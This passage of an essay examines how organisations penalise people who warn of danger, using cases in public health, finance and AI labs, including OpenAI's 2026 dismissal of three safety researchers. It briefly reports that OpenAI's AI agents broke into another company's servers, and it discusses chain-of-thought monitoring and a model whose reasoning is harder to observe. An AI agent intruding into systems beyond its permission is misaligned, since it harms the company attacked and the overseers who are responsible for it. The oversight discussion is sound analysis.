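Other health officials did not necessarily see it that way. One leading epidemiologist told Neustadt and Fineberg that Sencer "was canned for doing his job". The penalty the next official fears for warning depends on what she believes happened to Sencer, and a private conversation on 4 February could do little to change the impression that the scene by the wall had made. Califano could have reduced the damage by saying publicly that the warning had been reasonable, whatever he thought of the programme.

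### The World Health Organization in 2009

In 2009 a different swine flu virus spread around the world, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. The disease proved milder than many had feared. By August 2010, when the WHO said the pandemic was over, it had counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. Later research put the real toll at well over 100,000.

Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating, and some suspected that drug companies had influenced it. Two senior Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, rejected the conspiracy theory but complained, according to Inside Story, that the WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic. It had dropped the requirements that the virus be completely new and that it cause widespread and severe disease, they said. Almost immediately, a virus appeared that met the new definition but not the old one.

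In 2011 an independent committee reported on the WHO's response. Its chairman was Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme with Neustadt. The committee found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the WHO for having no consistent measure of how severe a pandemic was and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over. The secrecy had made it hard to answer suspicions that some advisers had ties to industry.

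The 2009 declaration was therefore right about spread, since the virus did reach most of the world. The dispute was about severity, which Mathews had also confused with spread in 1976. "Pandemic" is a yes-or-no label, and many people took it to mean something like the 1918 flu. The warning would have been easier to judge afterwards if officials had stated separately how far the virus would probably travel and how many of the infected would probably die.

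### Ebola in 2014

Five years later the WHO made the opposite mistake and acted too late. It declared an international emergency over Ebola on 8 August 2014, when the disease had been spreading in West Africa for months and had killed about 1,000 people. Cheng and Satter (2015) revealed in *Emails*, a report for the Associated Press, that WHO staff had raised the possibility of a declaration two months earlier. According to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, senior officials in the WHO's African office had asked headquarters for stronger action in June, when the outbreak was already the deadliest on record for Ebola.

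The leaked emails gave several reasons for waiting. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* lists fears that a declaration would anger the countries involved, hurt their economies or interfere with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. According to BuzzFeed News' *WHO*, a WHO spokesperson replied that "political considerations did not play a role" but would not answer detailed questions about the delay. An expert panel later sided with the critics, blaming a bureaucratic culture and "a hope that the crisis could be managed by good diplomacy", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response*.

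This may be a case of accountability ping-pong, with the WHO slow to declare an emergency in 2014 because critics had attacked it for declaring a pandemic in 2009. That link is an inference from the order of events. Margaret Chan was director-general both times, and Keiji Fukuda, her chief adviser on the 2009 pandemic, was in charge of health security in 2014. Both would have remembered the criticism. But it is not among the reasons that the Associated Press drew from the emails, or among the panel's main findings as the newspaper reported them. Confirming the link would take testimony or a document from inside the WHO.

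The reasons in the emails also differ from the engineer's worry about being wrong. WHO officials knew the Ebola outbreak was real. They worried that announcing an emergency would harm trade, travel and relations with governments, and some of those harms were real too. A country that expects to lose flights and exports when the WHO declares an emergency has good reason to resent the declaration, and may delay reporting its next outbreak.

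### Nancy Messonnier's briefing

On 25 February 2020, Nancy Messonnier, who ran the CDC's centre for respiratory diseases, told reporters that the new coronavirus would spread in the United States and that the question was now "exactly when". She warned that it might severely disrupt everyday life. The country then had few known cases, nearly all connected to travel, and she said that the immediate risk was low. She based her forecast on what was happening in other countries and on work by her colleagues, who thought the CDC had probably already missed some infected travellers.

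Messonnier and the CDC's communications staff had deliberately made the message personal. Earlier briefings had also included advice to prepare, without much effect, so this time she described what she was doing at home and what she had told her family. The health secretary, Alex Azar, held another briefing that afternoon. Messonnier later judged that it had covered much the same facts with less urgency.

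The president, Donald Trump, was angry and, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by AlterNet (2020), a partisan site, wanted to fire Messonnier. She told congressional investigators that in the days after the briefing she had phone calls of about ten minutes each with the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, and with Azar (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Interview of Nancy Messonnier*, 2021). She remembered being upset after the call with Azar. The health department's lawyer cited executive privilege to stop her from saying what either man had told her.

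Some of her other answers to the investigators make her treatment look milder. She said she knew of no employment action against her and that nobody had told her to soften her language. She gave four more briefings over the next week and a half. In March the CDC abolished her role as its spokesperson for the response, and she went back to running her centre, where she worked on the vaccine programme. She stayed at the agency until May 2021.

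The effect of Messonnier's warning on the CDC's freedom to speak is less clear. The procedure for approving the agency's briefings changed after 25 February, and after 9 March it gave none until June. *Messonnier, Birx Detail Political Interference In Coronavirus Response*, a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, says her statement led to these restrictions. Messonnier's own explanation was that the White House had started holding regular briefings, which left less need for hers. The timing fits both explanations, since a White House would probably want to lead in any national emergency.

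Her colleagues had other reasons to be nervous. The Day's *CDC officials describe intense pressure, job threats from Trump White House* reports a months-long campaign against Anne Schuchat, the CDC's second-in-command, by Trump appointees who thought her grim assessments reflected badly on the president. Schuchat had worked at the CDC for 32 years, and colleagues told investigators that in the summer of 2020 she openly wondered whether she would lose her job.

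By mid-March the virus was spreading widely in the United States, so Messonnier had been right. But the anger came within days of her briefing, before anybody could know whether she was right, so it cannot have been a penalty for a false alarm.

### Li Wenliang's reprimand

The same thing had happened in China two months earlier, with a much harsher response. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told an online group of his medical school classmates that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS, a deadly disease that had spread from China in 2003. In a second message, also quoted by Human Rights in China, he wrote that tests had confirmed a coronavirus but its exact type was still unknown.

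On 3 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading false information "without verification, causing adverse social impact". The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases* reports that Li received a formal reprimand, with a threat of arrest, within a week of his messages. CGTN's *Wuhan police apologize for reprimanding doctor who sounded early alarm on COVID-19* (2020) says the police had him acknowledge a "misdemeanor". He went back to work, started coughing on 10 January and died of COVID-19 on 7 February, aged 34.

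Li's one mistake was calling the disease SARS when it was a new one caused by a related virus. He had corrected the diagnosis as far as anyone could at the time, and precautions against SARS would also have protected doctors well against the new virus. The police could perhaps say that they had acted against a false statement, but they also complained of its effect on the public, which would have been the same or greater if it had been fully accurate.

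After Li's death caused public outrage, China's top disciplinary body sent a team to Wuhan. In March 2020 it called the reprimand "inappropriate" and criticised irregular procedures (Caixin Global, 2020). The police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to Li's family. The officers who silenced Li were disciplined only after the outbreak had become a pandemic. The deputy head of the police station received a demerit and another officer a warning, both milder than the arrest Li had been threatened with for telling his classmates about a danger.

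### A penalty for being right

The engineer's formula needs another term to cover these cases. Let d be the penalty she suffers for the disturbance her warning causes, such as a fall in the share price, a frightened public or an embarrassed superior. She pays it whenever she warns, whether or not the event happens. Warning now costs her d + (1 − p)f on average and silence still costs pvm, so she should warn when

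p > (f + d)/(f + vm).

With the earlier numbers (f = 1 and vm = 1), her threshold is 50% without d, 75% if d is 0.5, and 100% if d is 1. At 100%, she stays silent even about a danger she is sure of.

Abolishing the penalty for false alarms no longer solves the problem. With f at zero and d at 0.5, her threshold is still 50%, the same as before the penalty was abolished. A promise not to punish honest mistakes would not have helped Messonnier or Li, because people reacted without first having to show that either was mistaken. A fair review after the event also comes too late if the angry phone call or police summons arrives the same week as the warning.

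An organisation can still have good reasons to care about disturbance, because a public warning can cause panic or push people into a harmful response. It is reasonable to ask employees to raise a concern with the people who can act on it before going to the press. But neither Li nor Messonnier would have broken such a rule. Li had written to a private group of fellow doctors, some of whom might soon be treating infected patients, and speaking to the public about the virus was Messonnier's job.

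## Finance: bank risk managers, IMF economists and stock analysts

Most of the officials described so far became known because something went badly wrong, but stock analysts leave a much fuller record. Thousands of them forecast the same companies' earnings under their own names, and researchers can see who later moves to a better firm and who drops out of the data. Much of the research on analysts tests a theory about why a forecaster may prefer being wrong with everybody else to being wrong alone.

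### Being wrong in company

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. This is wasteful for society but can be rational for managers who worry about their reputations, because employers try to work out from their decisions which of them are able. The key assumption, as summarised in Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011), is that able people see parts of the same truth while the others see unrelated noise. Able people therefore tend to agree, even when an event surprises them all.

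Suppose that half of all forecasters are able. Able forecasters all see the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. Each of the others in effect tosses a coin. Among 400 pairs of forecasters who each report what they see, both are able in 100 pairs, and they are wrong together 20 times. Only one is able in 200 pairs, and both are wrong 20 times. Neither is able in the last 100, and both are wrong 25 times. The second forecaster is able in 30 of the 65 pairs who are wrong together, or 46%. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

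| Chance that the second forecaster is able | Agreed with the first | Disagreed with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Proved right | 65% | 53% |
| Proved wrong | 46% | 13% |

Agreeing with the first forecaster is better for the second forecaster's reputation, whether he turns out to be right or wrong. If his evidence contradicts the first forecast, the two cancel out and he has an even chance of being right whichever forecast he makes. If he reports what he sees, employers will think, on average, that there is a 33% chance he is able. If he copies the first forecast and they believe he is being honest, they will put that chance at about 56%. His evidence is lost when he copies, and once employers eventually realise that people do this, they will learn nothing from the second forecast.

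Now suppose that his colleagues all say no crisis is coming, and that employers judge him by this table. If he warns of a crisis and none comes, he ends up 52 points worse off than if he had agreed with his colleagues. If he agrees with them and a crisis comes, he ends up only 7 points worse off than if he had warned. He should therefore warn only if he is at least 88% sure that a crisis is coming. The penalties for a false alarm and a miss both depend on what his colleagues said.

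Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this kind of copying does not generally require able people to share the same evidence. The first forecast makes one outcome look more likely, so a second forecaster who wants to look right has a reason to repeat it. The problem can therefore arise wherever people speak in turn and care about seeming competent.

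### What boldness costs a young analyst

The best-known test is Hong, Kubik and Solomon's *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000). They used I/B/E/S, a commercial database of analysts' forecasts, and counted analysts who disappeared from it as having lost their jobs. They measured boldness by how far an analyst's forecasts were from the consensus of others covering the same stocks.

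Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts, even when the researchers allowed for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts seem to have understood this, because they stayed closer to the consensus.

That caution probably deprives investors of useful information. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Analysts with more experience, a better record or a job at a larger brokerage were more likely to make bold forecasts. Part of the reason must be that better analysts have more worth saying, but the pattern also fits the idea that people with established reputations risk less by disagreeing.

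*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (Yan, 2025) separated the two explanations by comparing analysts who had won an award with runners-up of similar ability. The results broadly supported a model in which a high reputation makes people less likely to follow the herd, because it protects them if they are wrong.

Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average give their own information too much weight, which is evidence against a simple account of herding, in which they would give it too little. Analysts did this most when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus. An analyst whose forecast is more favourable than the consensus may be in a very different position from one whose forecast is less favourable.

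### Good news pays

Brokerage houses seem to treat the two differently. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed 12,336 analysts at 619 houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on the analysts' pay, so they looked at moves between the ten or so most prestigious houses, such as Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, and the rest.

They ranked the analysts covering each stock by the size of their errors, from 0 for the least accurate to 100 for the most accurate, and averaged each analyst's scores. The least accurate tenth were 62% more likely than others to move down from a top house, and the most accurate tenth were 52% more likely to move up to one. Accuracy therefore mattered to analysts' careers, as the houses' research directors had always said.

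Optimism also mattered. The 10% of analysts who most often forecast above the consensus were 38% less likely than equally accurate analysts to move down to a lesser house, and 90% more likely to move up from one. But fewer than 3% of experienced analysts at the lesser houses moved up in a given year, so the 90% increase raises the chance to only about 5%.

Hong and Kubik's explanation is that optimistic analysts help their firms sell shares and win business from the companies they cover. They retell the story of Jonathan Cohen, an internet analyst at Merrill Lynch who relied on valuation models and would not accept companies' projections. He left, and the firm hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow the companies' projections. After the internet stocks Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill Lynch assigned him to cover Microsoft, a coveted assignment.

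An analyst who warns that a company will disappoint is therefore penalised for delivering bad news as well as for any mistake, much as Messonnier was at the CDC. This effect should be stronger when the brokerage has more to lose. Hong and Kubik found that accuracy mattered less to analysts' careers, and optimism more, when they covered companies whose shares their own brokerage had recently brought to market. They report a similar shift in the late 1990s. But these comparisons are statistically much weaker than the main results, and several of the differences could easily be due to chance.

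Reputation protected people here too. Very inaccurate analysts were generally more likely to move down, but not if they had made the first team in the previous year's poll by the magazine Institutional Investor. Such protection may free people to disagree, but it does not necessarily produce more warnings, because they can also use that freedom to please clients. *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* reports that analysts who narrowly won a place in the magazine's rankings became more optimistic than those who narrowly missed one.

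### When leaving is a promotion

The 2000 study's assumption that few analysts left the database for a better job is doubtful for more recent years. For *Navigating Wall Street*, Cen, Ornthanalai and Schiller (2017) searched LinkedIn and similar sites for analysts who had left between 2007 and 2013. Of the 1,825 they traced, 587 (32%) had joined hedge funds, mutual funds or other investment firms. These 587 had been no less accurate than those who stayed, and bolder analysts were more likely to make the move.

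The older method may therefore count some analysts as punished for boldness when they were in fact hired for it. When Cen and colleagues excluded analysts who had joined investment firms, the link between poor accuracy and leaving became clearer. This supports the original finding about accuracy, but the finding about boldness is less secure.

*When Public Information Goes Private* (2025) extended the period to 2016 and put the share joining investment firms at about 25%. It also found that the least accurate tenth of analysts were less likely to get these jobs.

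Both studies traced only slightly more than half of the people they looked for. People whose careers have collapsed are presumably less likely to keep their online profiles up to date, so the true share of happy departures may be lower. Data from after 2007 also can't show where analysts went in the 1990s, when there were far fewer investment firms to hire them.

### Why a crisis is harder to score than earnings

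Earnings forecasts are among the easiest forecasts to judge. The company publishes the actual figure on a known date, and other analysts predict the same figure. The average analyst covers about nine companies and so makes about 45 annual forecasts in five years. The forecast also does not change the result, whereas a warning can if people act on it.

Even so, employers can learn only a limited amount from the scores. Four-fifths of the analysts in Hong and Kubik's sample had average accuracy scores between 41 and 61 out of 100, and some of that spread must be luck. A bank's risk manager might give one serious warning in a career, about an event with no agreed definition or date. If brokerage houses let optimism influence careers despite having so much evidence of accuracy, a bank with almost none could do so far more easily.

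### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore became head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS in 2002. In *Paul Moore's memo in full*, Moore (2009) told a parliamentary committee that he had overseen managers' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, and reported to the chief financial officer. He said he had warned that the bank was "going too fast", and that its aggressive sales and lending put customers and financial stability at serious risk. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him. According to the journalist Ian Fraser, Moore claims this happened in November 2004, after he had presented his research to the board and its audit committee.

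Crosby disputed this account, later telling another parliamentary inquiry that HBOS had not "in any way removed Paul because he was a source of challenge", according to The Herald. The accountancy firm KPMG examined the dismissal in April 2005 and did not attribute it to Moore being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions", according to the finding quoted in Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*.

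KPMG was also the bank's auditor, which Moore told the Sunday Herald was an obvious conflict of interest. It is unclear who ordered the report, since Risk.net's *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* names the FSA and The Herald names HBOS. Moore also argues that the bank could not have made him redundant, because the regulator required somebody to do his job. But a bank can merge a required role with another and choose a different person to fill it.

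The evidence for what Moore said about the bank is stronger than the evidence for his account of why he lost his job. The FSA had known of weaknesses in HBOS's risk management since the end of 2002, and a review by PricewaterhouseCoopers confirmed them. In December 2004, just after Moore's dismissal, the FSA found that the group's risk staff still lacked the influence they needed.

HBOS nearly collapsed in the autumn of 2008. Lloyds rescued it in an emergency takeover, and the combined bank received £17 billion of taxpayers' money, according to The Independent. Crosby had by then become deputy chairman of the FSA. He resigned after Moore gave evidence in February 2009, more than four years after the dismissal.

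A 2013 report on HBOS by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that risk managers had low status, and that the people who ran the group's risk function lacked experience in the work and knew that their chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank. Few of them would have gained much by annoying executives who might later promote them. After the report, James Crosby, HBOS's former chief executive, gave up his knighthood and part of his pension.

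The commission also found that most of the losses that ruined HBOS came from corporate and overseas lending and from the bank's own investments. Moore had mainly complained about sales to ordinary customers. He was right that HBOS was growing too fast for its controls, but he did not predict those losses. His warning would have been justified even if the bank had survived, because the FSA could see the weak controls at the time.

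### Economists at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn its member countries of financial danger. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), a report by its internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, examined why the IMF gave so little warning between 2004 and 2007.

Staff told the evaluators that the incentives favoured agreeing with the prevailing view. Several senior people thought strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Others saw that colleagues who held the prevailing view suffered no penalty even when it proved wrong. These are almost exactly the incentives in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

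Economists who dealt with large countries also doubted that management would support them in a dispute with a government. Governments rarely asked the IMF to replace members of the team assigned to them, but staff throughout the organisation knew of the cases, and the evaluators thought this might have led people to censor themselves.

The IMF's teams were more comfortable giving harsh assessments to smaller and poorer countries. Fear of powerful governments could explain this, but so could most IMF economists' sincere belief that the United States and other rich countries had safe, sophisticated financial systems.

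The staff surveys do not show how many economists had seen the danger and kept it to themselves. When one department surveyed its own staff in October 2009, 98% thought it important to prioritise vulnerabilities and crisis risks, and just under half thought the department was good at assessing them, according to the evaluation's *Area Department Survey of Staff*. In a separate survey, most respondents said that their research and its conclusions had to fit the IMF's views. After a disaster, people may also say they were afraid to speak because it is more flattering than admitting they noticed nothing.

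The IMF's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, accepted that the IMF had not warned in a "sufficiently early, pointed, and effective way", and management broadly endorsed the recommendations. IMF staff were more combative in their written response (2011). They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation", and argued that they had considered contrary views but wrongly judged the evidence against those views to be stronger. Most financial experts outside the IMF had missed the crisis too. The staff also blamed missing data, a concern many IMF board members shared. The evaluators considered this secondary, because the IMF had ignored or misread much of the data it did have.

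The sharpest disagreement was over a recommendation that the IMF be more willing to err on the side of emphasising risks. Staff replied that this could encourage routine lists of everything that might go wrong, which would produce more false alarms and make governments less likely to listen. They had a point, because a list of thirty risks without probabilities protects its writers just as vague wording does, since one of the thirty will usually happen. But the objection does not apply to an economist who gives a probability for one danger and explains the evidence.

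In his 2011 statement to the board, Strauss-Kahn suggested letting outside experts, including some known to disagree, comment on staff reports. These experts would have no IMF career to lose, but they would also have less access to confidential information. They could therefore supplement internal dissent but hardly replace it.

### Rajan in 2005 and Whitney in 2010

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, had spoken up in August 2005, when he presented his paper *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at a meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The meeting honoured Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as head of the US Federal Reserve, and many attendees admired the financial system he had overseen.

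Rajan argued that the way investment managers were paid encouraged them to take risks that rarely went wrong but were disastrous when they did. It also encouraged them to copy their peers, because that kept them from falling far behind. He thought these incentives might have made a catastrophic meltdown more likely, though still improbable, and described how banks might stop lending to one another. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called the basic premise of Rajan's paper misguided.

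Banks did stop lending to one another in 2007 and 2008, and Rajan became famous for having predicted the crisis. His 2005 warning was more modest than that reputation suggests, as he gave no date or numerical probability. He deserved credit even then for identifying important weaknesses and explaining how they could cause a crisis.

The attack did him little lasting harm. He was on leave from the University of Chicago while at the IMF, returned there afterwards, and became governor of India's central bank in 2013. Few junior economists could have counted on a professorship to return to if such a speech had gone badly.

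On 31 October 2007, Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst at CIBC World Markets, wrote that Citigroup was short of capital. She said the bank, then one of the world's largest, would need to raise more than $30 billion, perhaps by selling assets or cutting its dividend. Citigroup's chief executive resigned within days, and the bank cut its dividend in January 2008. Whitney based her argument on the bank's published accounts, so other analysts could check it before anybody knew the outcome.

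In December 2010 Whitney told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that there could be 50 to 100 or more sizeable defaults on bonds issued by American states, cities and other local bodies. She said they would amount to hundreds of billions of dollars. Asked when people should start to worry, she said within the next 12 months. Many took this to mean the defaults would come in 2011, though her defenders pointed out that she had not strictly said so.

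Defaults in 2011 were far below that total, and the forecast was too high even over a longer period. Detroit went bankrupt in 2013 with about $18 billion of debt, and Puerto Rico later defaulted with about $70 billion outstanding, but together these are still well short of hundreds of billions.

Whitney's reputation suffered badly, and critics often cited the forecast as proof that she had just been lucky about Citigroup. Cen and colleagues note that she launched her own hedge fund in 2013, so she still had a career, but the fund soon closed.

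People who give warnings need not avoid numbers, even though Rajan gave none and Whitney's embarrassed her. The problem with her second forecast was the evidence behind it. Her long published study of state finances gave good reasons to worry about budgets, but it did not contain the default forecast. Governments can cut services or raise taxes before they stop paying bondholders. An editor who asked how she had reached "hundreds of billions" could have found the weakness before the broadcast.

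### Giving risk managers more rank and pay

Moore reported to an executive and could be overruled or removed. If he had been more senior, the bank might have found it harder to ignore him. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether a risk manager's standing makes a difference at large American bank holding companies.

They built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management. It reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met.

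During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and less exposure to extreme losses in their share prices. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with less exposure to extreme losses and higher returns on assets in the next. This counts against the objection that powerful risk managers merely stop banks from making money.

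Reporting lines may also matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012) that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive.

Neither study can show that promoting a risk manager would have saved a reckless bank. Cautious directors are more likely both to appoint a powerful risk officer and to avoid dangerous loans, so their bank might have done well without the appointment. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by following the same banks over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between them. But if a new, more cautious chief executive promotes the risk officer and cuts back lending in the same year, this method can't separate the effects of the two changes.

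Their index also measures formal standing, and the results do not show how many warnings risk managers gave or how often they were right. A well-paid risk officer may be harder to ignore, but she also has a larger salary to lose, so whether she speaks up may depend more on who controls her pay than on how much she earns.

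## OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers and the protection of AI lab staff

AI labs also employ people to look for risks in what their colleagues are building. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

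### From a leak inquiry to three dismissals

In July, OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. It let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

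On 1 September, the technology news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Safety researchers look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The three researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper arguing that this check was useful but fragile. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a later Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source.

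All three were outspoken that month. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that on 10 September Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang warned that rushing towards AI that improves itself was dangerous.

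Also in September, OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

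### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They deny being the source for The Information's article, and say it hurt their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to models that people cannot monitor.

The letter defends each of them separately. Korbak says that nobody had handled an investigation like this before, that OpenAI was still writing the rules, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni says he told his managers what he was doing with other companies, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported the work. Wang had once had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove her access, that it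 failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang says she was told she had accessed the executive's email.

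OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader had told staff two days earlier, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

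### What the public evidence can and cannot settle

The dismissed researchers' public comments are unlikely to fully explain why they lost their jobs. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter about slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and OpenAI could have dismissed any of them for voicing concern in public. This is much weaker evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI objected to the researchers' contacts with outside evaluators, because far fewer employees worked closely with evaluators.

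The disappearing messages are hard to interpret. Someone leaking company secrets would want their messages to vanish, but many people who care about privacy use the same setting for everything. If the messages are gone, nobody can use them to prove a leak or to clear the people who sent them.

Other records probably exist. The IT department's log should show whether Wang asked it to remove her access, and the mail server's log may show how many of the executive's messages she opened. Balesni's managers know what he told them, and OpenAI could compare the original documents with the versions he shared. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of this, and it may have good reasons, including the privacy of the people involved and the secrecy of its model designs. But without these records, outsiders cannot tell whether the breaches were serious or only technical.

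Even proof of a serious breach would not show why OpenAI dismissed a researcher, because a company can enforce a real rule against people it finds troublesome and overlook the same conduct in others. Ruling that out would require knowing how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal for work or read a message meant for somebody else. The same difficulty arises with the Israeli officer who said the army had singled him out after October 7.

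Nobody has shown that the three researchers' warnings were false, and OpenAI does not say that they were. The research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations to give outside auditors access, ensure that models can still be monitored, and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. Three weeks is too short a time to disprove a forecast that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. If the researchers are right about why they lost their jobs, OpenAI penalised them for raising concerns or for how they raised them, not for a false alarm. The same happened to Messonnier and Li during the COVID-19 outbreak.

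The dismissals can discourage other warnings even if OpenAI is entirely right. An engineer who still works there knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outside experts, but she doesn't know which messages OpenAI objected to. Suppose she thinks a warning carries a one in ten chance of dismissal, and that dismissal would be five times as bad for her as an ordinary false alarm. On average, the risk of dismissal is then half as bad for her as an ordinary false alarm, which is enough to raise how sure she must be before warning from 50% to 75%.

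OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three by publishing the rules for talking to outside groups. Korbak and colleagues ask for this. OpenAI partly did so on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups. The pilot's protocols include a section on discussions with employees.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but METR is one of the four groups, so this has not happened so far. Their fear of narrower access looks better founded. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot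 and praised the choice of groups but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

### The disputes of 2024

OpenAI employees already had reasons to be suspicious of the company. In May 2024, journalists revealed that it had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of people who refused. For many departing staff, those shares were most of what they had earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company changed its documents and released most former employees from the agreements.

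A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for comment. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers Aschenbrenner's account of an earlier dispute, in which he sent board members a memo calling the company's security too weak and received a warning from human resources. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him, when it might otherwise have warned him again. OpenAI said that his concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

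Like the 2026 case, this one involves a safety researcher, an outside reader, an alleged leak and a company that denies any link to the concerns the researcher had raised. The similarity is weak evidence that the company has a policy of dismissing people who raise such concerns. People who worry about safety are more likely than others to share documents with outside experts, so a company that enforced its secrecy rules evenly would also dismiss a disproportionate number of them.

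In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reports that the letter asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, and would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would also support open criticism, and would not retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

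OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reasonably complained that the letter called the companies reckless without giving many details. The signatories could answer that confidentiality agreements were the reason, but readers still could not judge whether their warnings were justified.

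The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. An engineer who feared that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might have had no broken law to report.

### Three laws

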